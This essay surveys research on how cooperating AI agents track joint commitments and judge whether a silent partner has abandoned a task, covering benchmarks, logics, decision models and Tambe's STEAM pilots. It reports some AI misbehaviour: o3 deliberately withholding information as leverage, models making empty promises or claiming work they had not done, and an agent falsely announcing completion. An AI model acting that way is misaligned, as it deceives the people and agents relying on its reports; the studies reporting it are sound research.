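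In a simple navigation task, well-matched pairs needed about 6 steps, while the others averaged between 23 and the limit of 30. To address this, Mu and colleagues propose an agent that models three hypothetical partners, one for each depth, and tracks how well each predicts the real partner to choose which prediction to follow. They report that the agent coordinated well with different kinds of partners.

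This helps A predict B's next move, but the model doesn't record any agreement between them. If B abandons the client, A's predictions start to fail, and A may conclude that it has misjudged how B reasons. In the repeated game, one reliable message such as "you take the first option" would also have removed the need to guess.

Some researchers have tried to do without nested beliefs. The psychologist Shteynberg argues that people can represent others' mental states as convergent with their own, whereas most research has studied how people represent differences. In the "Imagined We" models, which formalize a related idea, each agent imagines a single mind that controls all the team members as if they were parts of its body. The agent then uses Bayesian inference (revising probabilities as evidence comes in) to estimate what that mind intends.

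Suppose two hunters could chase an animal on the left or one on the right, and one hunter starts by thinking each is equally likely to be "our" target. Her partner steps left. If a single mind would be three times as likely to make that move when pursuing the left-hand animal as when pursuing the other, she raises the probability of the left-hand target to 75% and heads that way. Her partner sees this and becomes more confident too. Tang, Stacy and colleagues found in *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* that agents could start from random guesses and converge on a joint intention in this way.

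People also manage this without talking. Gong, Tang and colleagues found, in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Collective Hunting*, that human players in a real-time hunting game established and maintained robust cooperation even with many potential targets. *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025) compared human players with the Imagined We model and with agents trained by trial and error to pursue a shared reward. The people and the Imagined We model maintained high team performance, but the reward-sharing agents couldn't. This suggests that a shared reward isn't enough to keep a team on one target when several are equally attractive.

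The results are less informative about partners leaving, because the hard part of these games is settling on a target and sticking to it. If a partner wanders off, the hunter could infer that "we" have changed our minds or that the partner has left the team. A model that treats everyone as part of a single agent allows only the first explanation, unless its designer adds a variable for who is still on the team.

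It is also unclear whether the model explains commitment. Zhao (2023) argues that people's representation of an imagined central agent has normative power, which would make it more than a prediction. But when a hunter infers that "we" are probably after the left-hand animal, her inference is still a prediction, and it doesn't explain why she shouldn't leave if she would rather hunt alone.

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) represents commitments as geometric shapes. A point stands for each agent's individual commitments. A line joins the points of two agents who have made a joint commitment, and a filled triangle joins the points of three. Each of these shapes is called a simplex, and a collection of them is a simplicial complex.

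In their example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party through a group chat, and Baldo accepts. If Carla says she can't come, she has a joint commitment not to come. They argue that this counts as a commitment because she can't expect there to be room for her if she turns up after all. If Carla never replies, Alex and Baldo have a joint commitment to come, and Carla has no joint commitment either way. If all three agree to come but only in separate private chats, each pair has a joint commitment, but the group of three has none.

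The logic makes the difference between silence and refusal precise. The formula D_G f means that group G is jointly committed to f. In a simplex X, it is true under these conditions:

```
D_G f is true in X if and only if
    every member of G has a point in X, and
    f is true in every simplex Y that contains
    those same points of G's members
```

If Carla never replied, she has no vertex in the simplex that joins Alex and Baldo, so D_G f is false there for the group of three whatever f is, even if f is "Carla stays at home". If she refused, she has a vertex there, and the group can be jointly committed to her staying at home.

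Unlike Carla, who never agreed to anything, B accepted the client and then went silent. In this logic, B's silence doesn't seem to remove B from the simplex, because B hasn't made a new choice. An extended version of the logic can represent how agents create and cancel commitments by keeping only the shapes that fit their latest choices. Someone would still have to decide whether a long silence counts as a choice.

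Cignarale and Rincon Galeana's logic also assumes that earlier communication has made joint commitments explicit and known to the agents, which the generals couldn't achieve. They model the group's commitment on distributed knowledge, which is what someone would know by combining everything the members know separately. A group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that none of its members knows. The diagram clearly records who has committed to what, but the agents therefore need some other way to make sure they all have the same diagram.

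Engineers have begun to build shared records of this kind. In *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026) designed a store in which the agents running a factory can register, monitor and retire intentions. Each entry contains a goal, a general approach, requirements and the context in which the intention is valid. One problem they want to prevent is stale intent, as when a machine keeps producing for a cancelled order. The context works much like the escape condition in a joint persistent goal. For example, B's entry could be valid only while B's operator leaves B on the job.

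In a demonstration by Markaj and colleagues, a production agent registered a batch that would use 92% of peak power from 14:00 to 16:00, and an energy agent registered a limit of 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. A language model translated both sentences into the standard form, and ordinary code detected the conflict before the batch ran. The system suggested delaying the batch until 17:00 or reducing its demand. It only gives advice, and the factory was simulated. The system doesn't yet have a part that compares what an agent declares with what it does. A would need that part if B had stopped writing the client but B's entry still listed it.

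| Approach | What A stores | What changes it | What happens if B leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested beliefs | A prediction of B's next action and an estimate of how deeply B reasons | B's observed actions | A's predictions fail, but A has no agreement to refer to |
| Imagined We | Probabilities for what "we" intend | The actions of every member | A may infer that the team has changed its goal |
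| Simplicial logic | Who is committed with whom, and to what | New choices by the agents | B stays in the record until it makes a new choice |
| Shared intention record | Goal, approach, requirements and context | Registering, updating or retiring an entry | The entry stays until someone retires it |

Agent A would do best to keep both a record of what agent B agreed to do and a running estimate of whether B is still acting on that agreement. The record alone can go on listing B as a partner long after B has left. A model that predicts behaviour can show that B is acting differently, but it doesn't contain what B agreed to do.

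### How language-model agents lose track of what they share

Yao and colleagues tested grounding in a negotiation game. Two agents drew on a common stock of resources, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. They exchanged up to five messages each, then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned anything. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each. The researchers used only problems that every model had solved alone when given full information.

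Exchanging messages raised pairs' joint reward from 18% to 63% of the best possible when the agents' individual best plans conflicted most, and from 57% to 87% when those plans were fully compatible. The models' individual ability couldn't explain the remaining gap. Agents stuck to early proposals, settled for equal splits when an unequal one would have earned more in total, and lost track of what they had agreed a few messages earlier.

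In some games the researchers wiped one agent's memory after each round, much as a new session would. The share of rounds with the best possible result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, though Claude didn't benefit from the shared history. But memory can also preserve a bad agreement. When goals were fully compatible and a Qwen pair had settled on less than the best possible result, pairs with intact memories repeated their previous orders in 31 of 51 rounds, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent had lost its memory. The samples are small, but they suggest that agents should sometimes reopen an agreement even when both remember it.

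The agents in this game had private rewards, so some of their failures may be ordinary bargaining problems. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams with a common goal. Agents in a simulated home had to find objects and put them in the right places. They either worked in parallel or were confined to separate rooms, so that they had to hand objects over. Messages were especially important in the handover tasks, where two agents running on Gemma4-31B succeeded 82% of the time with messages and 18% without.

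In 1% to 1.5% of runs, a false belief that the job was finished spread through the team. In one example, an agent announced, "All items have been successfully placed on the bathroom counter. The task is complete." All the agents then waited until time ran out. No team with a false report of completion succeeded, while other teams succeeded on 73.7% of parallel tasks and 40.9% of handover tasks.

The size of these gaps is a little misleading. A team that stops for good because of a false report has almost by definition failed, so the gap mainly measures how often the other teams succeeded. Such reports were also rare, so they lowered the overall success rate by at most about one percentage point. They matter more as an example of how a false mutual belief can end a joint persistent goal. Nobody had broken the commitment or failed to inform the others, and the objects were still in the wrong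 places.

Smaller mistakes spread in the same way. One agent announced that it had found the wineglass, then picked up a bowl and put that on the kitchen table. The others received the false report and stopped looking for the wineglass.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a shared memory that every agent could read and write. They instructed agents to mark a subtask as satisfied only after the environment had confirmed it, to claim their next subtask so no other agent started it, and not to guess what another agent had done. With Qwen3-VL models, the shared memory raised success on parallel tasks and used much less text than messages did, but lowered success on handover tasks. This fits the theory fairly well, because agents can divide work by reading a record at slightly different times, but a handover needs both agents in the same place at once.

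### When an agent ignores the shared log

Suppose A and B share a log with the entry "A will not move the orders until B confirms that the client is ready". A then moves the orders without confirmation. It isn't obvious whether A knew about the condition.

Halpern and Moses mainly use a definition on which an agent knows whatever follows from its "view", the information on which its knowledge depends. The agent doesn't have to be aware of a fact or compute it to know it. If the log was part of both agents' views, the condition could be common knowledge even though A never used it. Halpern and Moses don't claim that this is the only correct definition. For some purposes, it makes more sense to say that a processor knows only what is explicitly written in its database, or only what it has the computing power to work out.

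What a language-model agent knows depends on what counts as its view. A file on disk has no influence on the model until the program loads it into the context. If the view is the current context, A didn't know about an entry it never loaded, and it can forget one that a summary has dropped. If A loaded the entry and moved the orders anyway, it knew about the condition in the formal sense, but that doesn't help B, who wanted the log so that it could rely on what A would do. Many of the coding agents that Khatua and colleagues studied had received their partner's plan and still worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out.

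A shared log can meet a formal definition of mutual knowledge and still be useless for cooperation if A's behaviour doesn't depend on the entry. A developer can test for this by running the same task with and without the entry. If A moves the orders at the same point in both runs, the entry isn't affecting that decision. The developer can also enforce the condition in software by blocking the tool for moving orders until the log contains B's confirmation, so that A can't break it by forgetting.

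Without such enforcement, B should consider how reliably A acts on log entries, as well as how reliable the network is. If A acts on them only 80% of the time, B can't be more than 80% confident that A will keep to the condition, however reliable the log is. In the earlier example, where a joint success was worth 10 and going ahead alone meant a loss of 90, B needed more than 90% confidence, so the log would not be enough for B to go ahead.

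## Finding out why a partner has stopped

Suppose B has agreed to write the client and then gone quiet. A's log shows what B agreed to do, but not why B is silent. B may never have received A's go-ahead, it may be unable or unwilling to write the client, or it may be working normally in a workspace that A can't see. To find out which, A needs observations that would differ between these cases.

| B could be | Or | What A can check |
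| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformed | Unable | Whether B makes progress after A resends the message and B restates it |
| Uninformed | Unwilling | Whether B had read the message when it turned to other work |
| Uninformed | Still working | Whether B's latest files use what the message told it |
| Unable | Unwilling | Whether B resumes once A removes the obstacle |
| Unable | Still working | Whether B keeps hitting the same error or passes new tests |
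| Unwilling | Still working | Whether B's recent actions bring the client closer to completion |

### Supplying what the partner lacks

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) distinguished failures caused by missing information from those caused by inability. Coding agents had to adapt to a fact about other agents' work that wasn't in their context. Without a message containing that fact, a small model and two frontier models from different vendors all scored 0. With the message, the frontier models scored 1.00 and the small model 0.60. From the first result alone, an observer could have concluded that none of the models could do the task. The small model's remaining failures came from weak execution, such as a stray edit or an unfinished migration.

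The experimenters knew which fact was missing, but A would have to guess, so it should resend everything B's part depends on. B may also seem to be ignoring the log when it only read it a minute too early. A can rule this out by comparing the time of B's last read with the time of A's entry. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 valid trials, and Google's Pro-tier model in none. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store, but also in whether they looked again after their partner had written.

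It is harder to tell whether a partner can't help or won't. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested this with groups of ten agents that all ran on the same model. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information that other agents might hold. When requests were automated, agents still had to decide whether to answer them. When answers were automated, agents still had to ask for the right pieces and submit their finished tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of what a perfect group would complete.

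| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered well but was bad at asking and submitting. OpenAI's o3 asked and submitted well but answered badly, and its written reasoning suggests that the poor answering was partly deliberate. In 39.3% of its recorded thoughts, o3 explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such thoughts. Withholding gained o3 nothing, so it seems to have been bargaining for an advantage that the game didn't offer.

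The other two cases are less clear. When agents chose their own requests, o3-mini answered about 95% of them, so it wasn't generally unwilling. The automated system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, which may have overwhelmed o3-mini. GPT-5 mini looks unwilling in the table, but a short protocol telling it to ask, send when asked and submit promptly doubled its output, while a bonus for sharing raised it by only 75%. Perhaps it hadn't understood that cooperating meant answering every request. These models are old, and the method is more useful than the scores. A could give B everything B would otherwise have to ask for, then see whether the client progresses.

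### Measuring how far B has strayed from the job

If A can see B's actions, it can compare them with what finishing the client would take. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, worked out how a creditor could do this:

1. Describe the starting state, the promised result, and what every available action requires and changes.
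2. Find the landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that produces the result. For example, a box can't fly to another city without first being at the airport.
3. Before each action, use the nearest landmarks to predict which actions would be useful next.
4. After each action, estimate how many steps remain on the way to the result.
5. Count the action as wasted if it wasn't among the predictions and the estimated distance increased.
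6. Infer abandonment if the number of wasted actions is greater than θ times the number of actions observed.

The threshold θ represents the creditor's patience. At any value of θ, the procedure also infers abandonment if it finds that the result has become permanently unreachable.

Step 5 combines two tests because each raises many false alarms on its own. In a delivery problem with drivers and trucks, only 19% of the actions that failed the landmark test were wasted, compared with 47% of those that failed the test using one of the distance estimates. When an action had to fail both tests to be flagged, every flagged action was wasted, and the combined test still caught 94% of the wasted actions.

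In one example, a truck promises to take a box from the airport to a certain address. It loads the box and drives to the address through two other places. Two of its four actions were wasted, so a creditor with a threshold of zero wasted actions concludes that the truck has abandoned the commitment, even though all it has left to do is unload the box.

In another example, a plane makes a pointless round trip, wasting two of its nine actions. With θ at 0.3, the creditor allows 2.7 wasted actions, so the plane still counts as committed. But the result depends on when the creditor checks. After five actions the allowance is only 1.5, so a creditor that checked continuously would have accused the plane, then withdrawn the accusation two actions later.

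### Choosing how patient to be

Suppose B has taken six useful steps toward the client, each lasting ten minutes. B might then spend two actions installing and removing a library that doesn't work before going back to the client, or it might start a different job and never return.

| θ | B tries a library, then continues | B leaves for another job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | A accuses B after 10 minutes | A notices after 10 minutes |
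| 0.3 | A never accuses B | A notices after 30 minutes |
| 0.5 | A never accuses B | A notices after 70 minutes |

At a threshold of 0.1, a single wasted action is enough to cross it (1 is greater than 0.7), and at that point the two versions look the same. At 0.5, A needs seven wasted actions to notice that B has left. If B had taken twelve useful steps before leaving, A would need thirteen, so A takes longer to notice the departure of a partner who has done more work. The middle value does well here only because the detour was short, since a third wasted action would have crossed that threshold too.

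A could instead estimate the probability that B has left. If A starts at 10%, and expects a working partner to waste one action in four and a departed one to waste every action, each wasted action multiplies the odds that B has left by four. After one, two and three wasted actions in a row, the probability is 31%, 64% and 88%. Earlier useful work doesn't slow this rise, and A can decide how high the probability must be before it replaces B by comparing the harm of replacing a working partner with the harm of waiting. Geib and Goldman built a probabilistic model of abandonment in 2003, but as Pereira and colleagues point out, it requires a library of the possible ways to pursue the goal.

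Pereira and colleagues tested their own procedure on eight kinds of planning problem. It made no mistakes on three of them, but on the two hardest it missed 40% of abandoned commitments at the higher thresholds. Its detection rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that each is based on only about five abandoned plans. The paper also gives the thresholds as 0, 10% and 30% in one place and 0, 5% and 10% in another, so it isn't clear which thresholds they tested.

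The procedure assumes that the creditor sees every action and has a complete description of what each one does. Nobody has such a description for a coding agent with a terminal. The procedure also can't detect when B goes silent. If B crashes, it takes no more actions, so the count of wasted actions never rises. A needs a deadline for that case, or a regular signal that B is running. The result is also the same whether B abandoned the task or the task became impossible, so A can't tell from it whether B is unwilling or unable to continue.

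Later work uses landmarks to infer which of several goals an agent is pursuing. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) treats a recently passed landmark as a sign that the agent is pursuing the corresponding goal. A would learn more from this than from a count of wasted actions. If B keeps passing landmarks of another customer's job, it is running and able to work, though its operator may have reassigned it. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) calls landmarks trivial if they are already true at the start or are part of the goal itself. A shouldn't credit B with records that A had moved before B began.

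### How coding agents let each other down

In practice, agents often can't watch each other. In the 652 CooperBench tasks of Khatua and colleagues, each agent had its own workspace and saw only its own feature. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% of them to unkept commitments, the only category of failure that resembles defection. If those runs were a random sample, the share among all failed runs could be from about 21% to 46%.

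The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly improve success. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. But agents tended to agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values that both features depended on.

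Khatua and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a reason why agents disregard what their partners tell them. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user might be misleading them. An agent that hears "I added the handler at line 50" looks for the handler, doesn't find it in its own copy of the code, and carries on as if it didn't exist. If this hypothesis is right, an agent that seems to be ignoring its partner may just have been unable to check what its partner said.

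Two agents may do as well as one if they have better working arrangements. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared arrangements on 47 CooperBench tasks, using the same model throughout. A single agent solved 26 tasks, and two working as peers solved fewer. Two agents using Relic, a system in which agents propose shared rules and software enforces them, solved 28. Working together no longer reduced the number of tasks solved, but the lead over the single agent is too small to mean much.

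Du and colleagues excluded 183 CooperBench tasks, over a quarter of the benchmark, as broken. Relic pairs solved 79.1% of the rest. Some of the original failures may therefore have been due to broken tasks and not to the partner. But broken tasks would have hurt single agents too, so they don't explain the gap between single agents and pairs.

In a larger team, each agent has more partners to keep track of. In a small test by Khatua and colleagues, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on simulated physical tasks, found a smaller drop, from 48.8% to 43.1% averaged over all models. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 changed comparatively little. Messages generally helped, but only partly made up for the lack of a combined view of what all the agents could see.

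### Promises that B could never have kept

B may also have promised something that its setup made impossible. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment and distinguish three kinds. B may lack the necessary tool, as when it promises to email the test results but can't send email. B may not be running when the work is due, as when it promises to finish tonight. Or B may promise that someone else will act, such as a security team that it has no way to assign. If A knows B's tools and what will start B again, it can recognize all three kinds as soon as B makes the promise.

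When the four small models had no tools and no description of how they would run, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty commitment, and another 8.7% claimed that they had already done something they hadn't. Giving them a scheduler, which can start the agent again later, reduced the combined failure rate to 14.8%. Even with the scheduler, the models failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that required it, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details.

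Tang and colleagues also tried telling the models plainly when they would run. Without tools, failures fell from 45.9% to 25.0%, mostly because the models now declined. With a scheduler, the explanation made no difference. When the models had to rewrite each reply that an automatic checker flagged, failures fell by 42.5 percentage points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler. In the rewritten replies, the models were honest about what wouldn't happen, but they still didn't schedule anything. Even that honesty would help A, which could then look for another agent to write the client.

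The checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered acceptable. Even after correcting for this, at least 31.5% of replies from the models without tools were failures. The test used single requests from users, about half of which the researchers wrote from templates, so the failure rate between agents could be quite different. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to make the necessary scheduler call for only 1.2% of its promises. An empty promise is therefore a more likely explanation when B runs on a small model.

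### What B can show, and when A should blame it

Much of what looks like defection may therefore be a lost message, a misunderstanding or a promise that B could never keep. Even toddlers respond differently to a partner who can't continue than to one who won't. A should not blame B until it has evidence of why B stopped.

In the meantime, A can protect the work by pausing the movement of orders and making its files read-only for B. It can undo both steps if B turns out to be innocent. Du and colleagues describe an incident, reported by the company Prime Intellect, in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code. It suspected interference by subagents (agents working under it) and gave its research advisors read-only instructions. This kind of restriction makes sense whether the changes were deliberate or accidental.

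B can also make its messages easier to check.

| What B tells A | Evidence B could attach | What A learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I got the go-ahead" | A restatement of the new layout | Whether B has the right information |
| "I'm still working on it" | A recent saved version of the client that A can open | Whether B is making progress |
| "I've added the check" | The changed lines, and a test that fails without them | Whether the work exists |
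| "I'll finish tonight" | The identifier of a scheduled task | Whether anything will start B |
| "It can't be done" | The command B ran and the error it got | Whether A gets the same error |

Khatua and colleagues recommend pasting function signatures, which state what a piece of code takes in and returns, and agreeing on exactly where each agent will insert its code. A signature lets A write code that fits B's, but it doesn't prove that B has written anything. To check that, A has to test the combined code, which Khatua and colleagues also recommend doing before anyone declares it safe. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* scores agents on the combined code because each agent can seem to have done well when judged alone.

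Agents may not supply such evidence unless something makes them. Du and colleagues gave new agents working rules that earlier teams had developed. Many of the rules were about reviewing and testing code before combining it. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of test cases without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules and 41.2% when software also enforced them. *Claim Plane* (2026) puts the check earlier, so that an agent needs approval before it changes shared code. It also describes Shepherd, a system that records what each agent does, so A could look up B's actions instead of asking about them.

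With records like these, A could establish that B had read the go-ahead, had what it needed to write the client, and had gone to work for a better-paying customer without its operator telling it to. A would then have good grounds for calling this a defection.

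## Asking the partner back, replacing it or continuing alone

A's records will usually be less complete than that. Typically, B has stopped responding, A has only a few guesses about why, and the database is in two layouts. A can still make a reasonable choice, because the choice depends mostly on how likely B is to return and how well A could manage without it, and A can roughly estimate both.

### How many times to ask

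Suppose shipping the change is worth 10, and A counts effort against that value in the same units. If B comes back, the two succeed with probability 0.9 and the remaining work takes 3 units of effort. If A goes on alone, it succeeds with probability 0.5 and the work takes 6. Dropping the goal is worth 0.

```
with B:  0.9 × 10 − 3 =  6
alone:   0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1
drop:                    0
```

Each request to B carries a penalty of 0.5, mainly for the time it takes. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is recoverable, meaning a message could still bring it back. If B is recoverable, it has a 50% chance of answering each request, and it resumes work once it answers. Otherwise it never answers.

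The first request therefore has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of an answer. An answer would move A from an option worth 0 to one worth 6, so the request brings in 1.8 on average and costs 0.5. If B stays silent, A should lower its estimate that B is recoverable. After n silences, Bayes' rule gives:

```
P(recoverable) = (0.6 × 0.5^n) / (0.6 × 0.5^n + 0.4)
```

| Request | Chance that B is recoverable | Chance of an answer | Average gain | Cost |
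| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 60% | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 43% | 0.21 | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| 3rd | 27% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4th | 16% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A should ask B up to three times. A fourth request isn't worth making, and the possibility of a fifth doesn't change that, because the chance of an answer keeps falling. If B answers none of the three, A should drop the goal, because continuing alone is worth −1. A should also leave a message saying so where B will find it, since there is still a 16% chance that B is recoverable, and B might otherwise finish a client that nobody needs.

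This plan brings B back 52.5% of the time and is worth about 2.0 overall. A fourth request would lower that by only about 0.01, so asking once too often does little harm. An agent with no limit on requests does much worse because, whenever B is gone for good, it keeps making requests that can't succeed, and each one lowers its total.

Now suppose A would succeed alone with probability 0.8. Continuing alone is then worth 2, and an answer from B adds only 4. The third request still adds 0.55 in expected value, slightly more than the 0.50 deducted for each request, but the fourth would add only 0.32. A should again ask three times, but then continue alone. The table shows this and other changes to the example, made one at a time.

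| Change to the example | Requests worth making | What A does after the last silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | Drops the goal |
| A would succeed alone with probability 0.8 | 3 | Continues alone |
| A new agent could replace B, with success 0.8 at cost 5 | 2 | Replaces B |
| A starts out 90% sure that B is recoverable | 6 | Drops the goal |
| A starts out 30% sure that B is recoverable | 2 | Drops the goal |
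| Any outcome without a working change costs another 3 in cleanup | 4 | Continues alone |

A's initial guess about B matters most here, so it helps A to find out why B stopped before deciding how often to ask B back. A waits less time for B when a good replacement is available, because it has less to gain from getting B back.

The last row includes cleanup, which the original example left out. A half-finished migration is worse than none, but the basic model assigns no loss to dropping the goal. With cleanup included, continuing alone still has a negative value (−2.5), but dropping the goal is worse (−3).

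The model also leaves out obligations and third parties. If A promised B that it would wait until five o'clock, B's failure to reply three times by noon doesn't cancel the promise. A could assign a penalty to breaking it, but then A would keep the promise only until an alternative outweighed the penalty. The figure of 10 also doesn't show whose benefit A is counting. Customers who can't read their orders, or a third agent that is still testing the client, may lose more from A's decision than A does. Finally, the model assumes that A is allowed to end the task, but that decision might be the user's.

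The calculation assumes that each request is a fresh chance to reach B. If A sends three messages in a minute while B is in the middle of a half-hour test run, A has observed only one silence and should update only once. A should space its requests out or send them through different channels.

### Whether language-model agents ask again

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how agents respond when a colleague misses a request. Its benchmark, UnCoBench, has 1,000 decision problems. In one of them, the agent has to find out whether any of three candidates qualifies to run a mine and, if so, add up that person's relocation package. Seven colleagues, all played by another language model, hold the records. In each round, the agent can question as many of them as it likes or wait.

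Each problem has one version where all the colleagues answer properly and another where one colleague overlooks the first request. The agent can't solve the problem without that colleague's records, so it has to notice the gap and ask again. Huang and colleagues ran 13 models on both versions, and the table shows five of those models.

| Model | Correct when everyone replies (%) | Correct when one colleague misses the first request (%) | Extra rounds |
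| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 97.4 | 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 99.1 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 89.3 | 1.07 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 51.9 | 2.64 |

Twelve of the 13 models lost at most 3.3 percentage points. Asking again should take about one extra round, which is what Gemini 3.8 Flash used. GPT-5.6 Sol used nearly three, and spent about half of that extra time waiting without asking anyone anything. In 43% of the problems, it also contacted the silent colleague more than once afterwards. Waiting didn't help because the colleague had never registered the request. The agent couldn't have known that, since a slow colleague would look the same, so waiting once is easier to defend than waiting several times.

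Muse-Glimmer-30B took almost as many extra rounds as GPT-5.6 Sol and still got about half the problems wrong. When the researchers told it which request was still open, it recovered most of the lost accuracy. It seems to have lost track of which partners hadn't answered, so keeping a list of open requests outside the conversation might be enough to fix this.

Keeping track gets harder when several colleagues go silent. Huang and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models. When the number of silent colleagues rose from one to three, GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 96.2% to 70.3% and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 87.5% to 47.0%. The other three models' scores changed by less than 6 points, though two of those models already got many problems wrong when everybody replied.

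A wrong answer can also do more damage than no answer. In another version of the problems, one colleague replies with information about the wrong thing, such as an April background check when the agent needed March. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped to 45.8%, compared with 90.7% for Claude Opus 5. In more than half of the problems, GPT-5.6 Sol never followed up. Huang and colleagues tried adding "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the instructions for four models, but it barely helped. If B answers A's second request by saying that the client is ready, A still has to check that B wrote it for the new layout.

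No colleague in UnCoBench is permanently unavailable. The missing records can always be obtained, so asking again is always the right response to silence, and an agent that never gave up would do very well. In the decision model, the chance that B is recoverable is 100%. The agent can't continue alone either, because the problems are unsolvable without the records. The benchmark therefore shows that most current models will ask again, but it can't show whether they know when to stop. To test that, researchers would have to make some colleagues permanently silent, penalize each request, and give credit for a justified "I couldn't find out".

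### Giving the role to someone else

Programs that failed to stop when they should have were a practical problem long before language models. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes simulated helicopter pilots that took part in military training exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one run, a company of helicopters halted while a scout flew ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. In another run, only the scout reached the halting point. It scouted the position anyway, then waited for the rest of the company, which no longer existed.

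The pilots followed coordination plans written for particular situations, and adding a new plan after each failure didn't keep up with the failures. Tambe replaced the plans with STEAM, a set of general teamwork rules built on the joint persistent goal. The designer states how roles combine in each task. An AND-combination needs every role, and an OR-combination needs only one. The designer can also state that one role depends on another, as when everyone in a formation follows the lead helicopter. The agents use this information to work out whether losing a particular member makes the task impossible as currently assigned. Losing one of eight helicopters in a fight usually doesn't, but losing the only scout does. So does losing B, since the migration is useless without the client.

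The team then takes on the repair as a joint task of its own:

1. Each member works out which agents or subteams could fill the missing role.
2. It rules out any whose present role the team can't spare.
3. A remaining candidate announces to the whole team that it is taking over.
4. It gives up any old duties that conflict with the new role.

If there is no candidate to replace the lost partner, the team declares a complete failure. This is also a joint decision, so no helicopter flies home without telling the others. STEAM couldn't replace the scout that hit the hillside, but this time the company returned to base instead of waiting.

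The announcement matters for A and B too, because it makes duplicate work less likely. Khatua and colleagues saw pairs of coding agents build the same function twice. The rule about indispensable roles is too strict for A and B. Read literally, it would stop A from taking over the client, because the team can't spare A from the migration. The rule makes sense for a helicopter, which can't scout and hold its position at the same time, but A can finish moving the records and then write the client.

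STEAM also has a rule for deciding whether a message is worth sending, and it works much like the decision model. Let τ be the probability that the teammates don't already know something, C_mt the penalty if they act without knowing it, and C_c the cost of the message. An agent sends the message only if:

```
τ × C_mt > C_c
```

Suppose A has dropped the goal after three silences, and B would waste 5 units of work if it came back without knowing that. The chance that B is recoverable is 0.16, so the expected waste is 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 units, and a message that takes 0.5 units of work is worth leaving.

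Tambe compared three teams of four pilots under six sets of conditions. Pilots that followed this rule completed the mission every time. Pilots that always sent a message also completed it, but they sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. Pilots that sent only the most urgent messages got stuck on the way to the battle position, even under normal conditions. The designers supplied most of the rough values (low, medium or high) that the rule used, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents could estimate the costs themselves.

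The repair also starts only once the team has noticed the loss. Pilots can see that a teammate has crashed. When Tambe applied STEAM to simulated soccer, he could reuse only 38% of the rules, and the players often couldn't tell that a teammate had failed, for instance in making a pass. A has the same difficulty with a partner that has gone quiet.

Replacement works best when team members are interchangeable and have shared what a substitute would need. In *The Adaptive Agent Architecture*, Kumar, Cohen and Levesque applied replacement to brokers, programs that pass requests from agents that need something done to agents that can do it. If a broker crashes, every agent that relied on it is cut off. Kumar and colleagues therefore made the brokers a team whose members commit to the team rather than to each other. They compare it to the New York Yankees, who would still be the Yankees if the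 club traded every player.

In their demonstration, three brokers tell each other the names and addresses of the agents registered with them. The experimenters then kill one broker. Another broker notices and tells the third, and both try to contact the agent that lost its broker. The first to succeed announces it, and the other stops trying. Since the team is also committed to having three brokers, the survivors start a new one and recruit it. The system keeps working as long as at least one broker is left.

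The brokers are committed to reconnecting an agent only while it is still registered, so they don't pursue one that has signed off properly. A could use the same test. It should try to reach B if B's entry in the shared log still lists the client, and look for a replacement if B has signed off.

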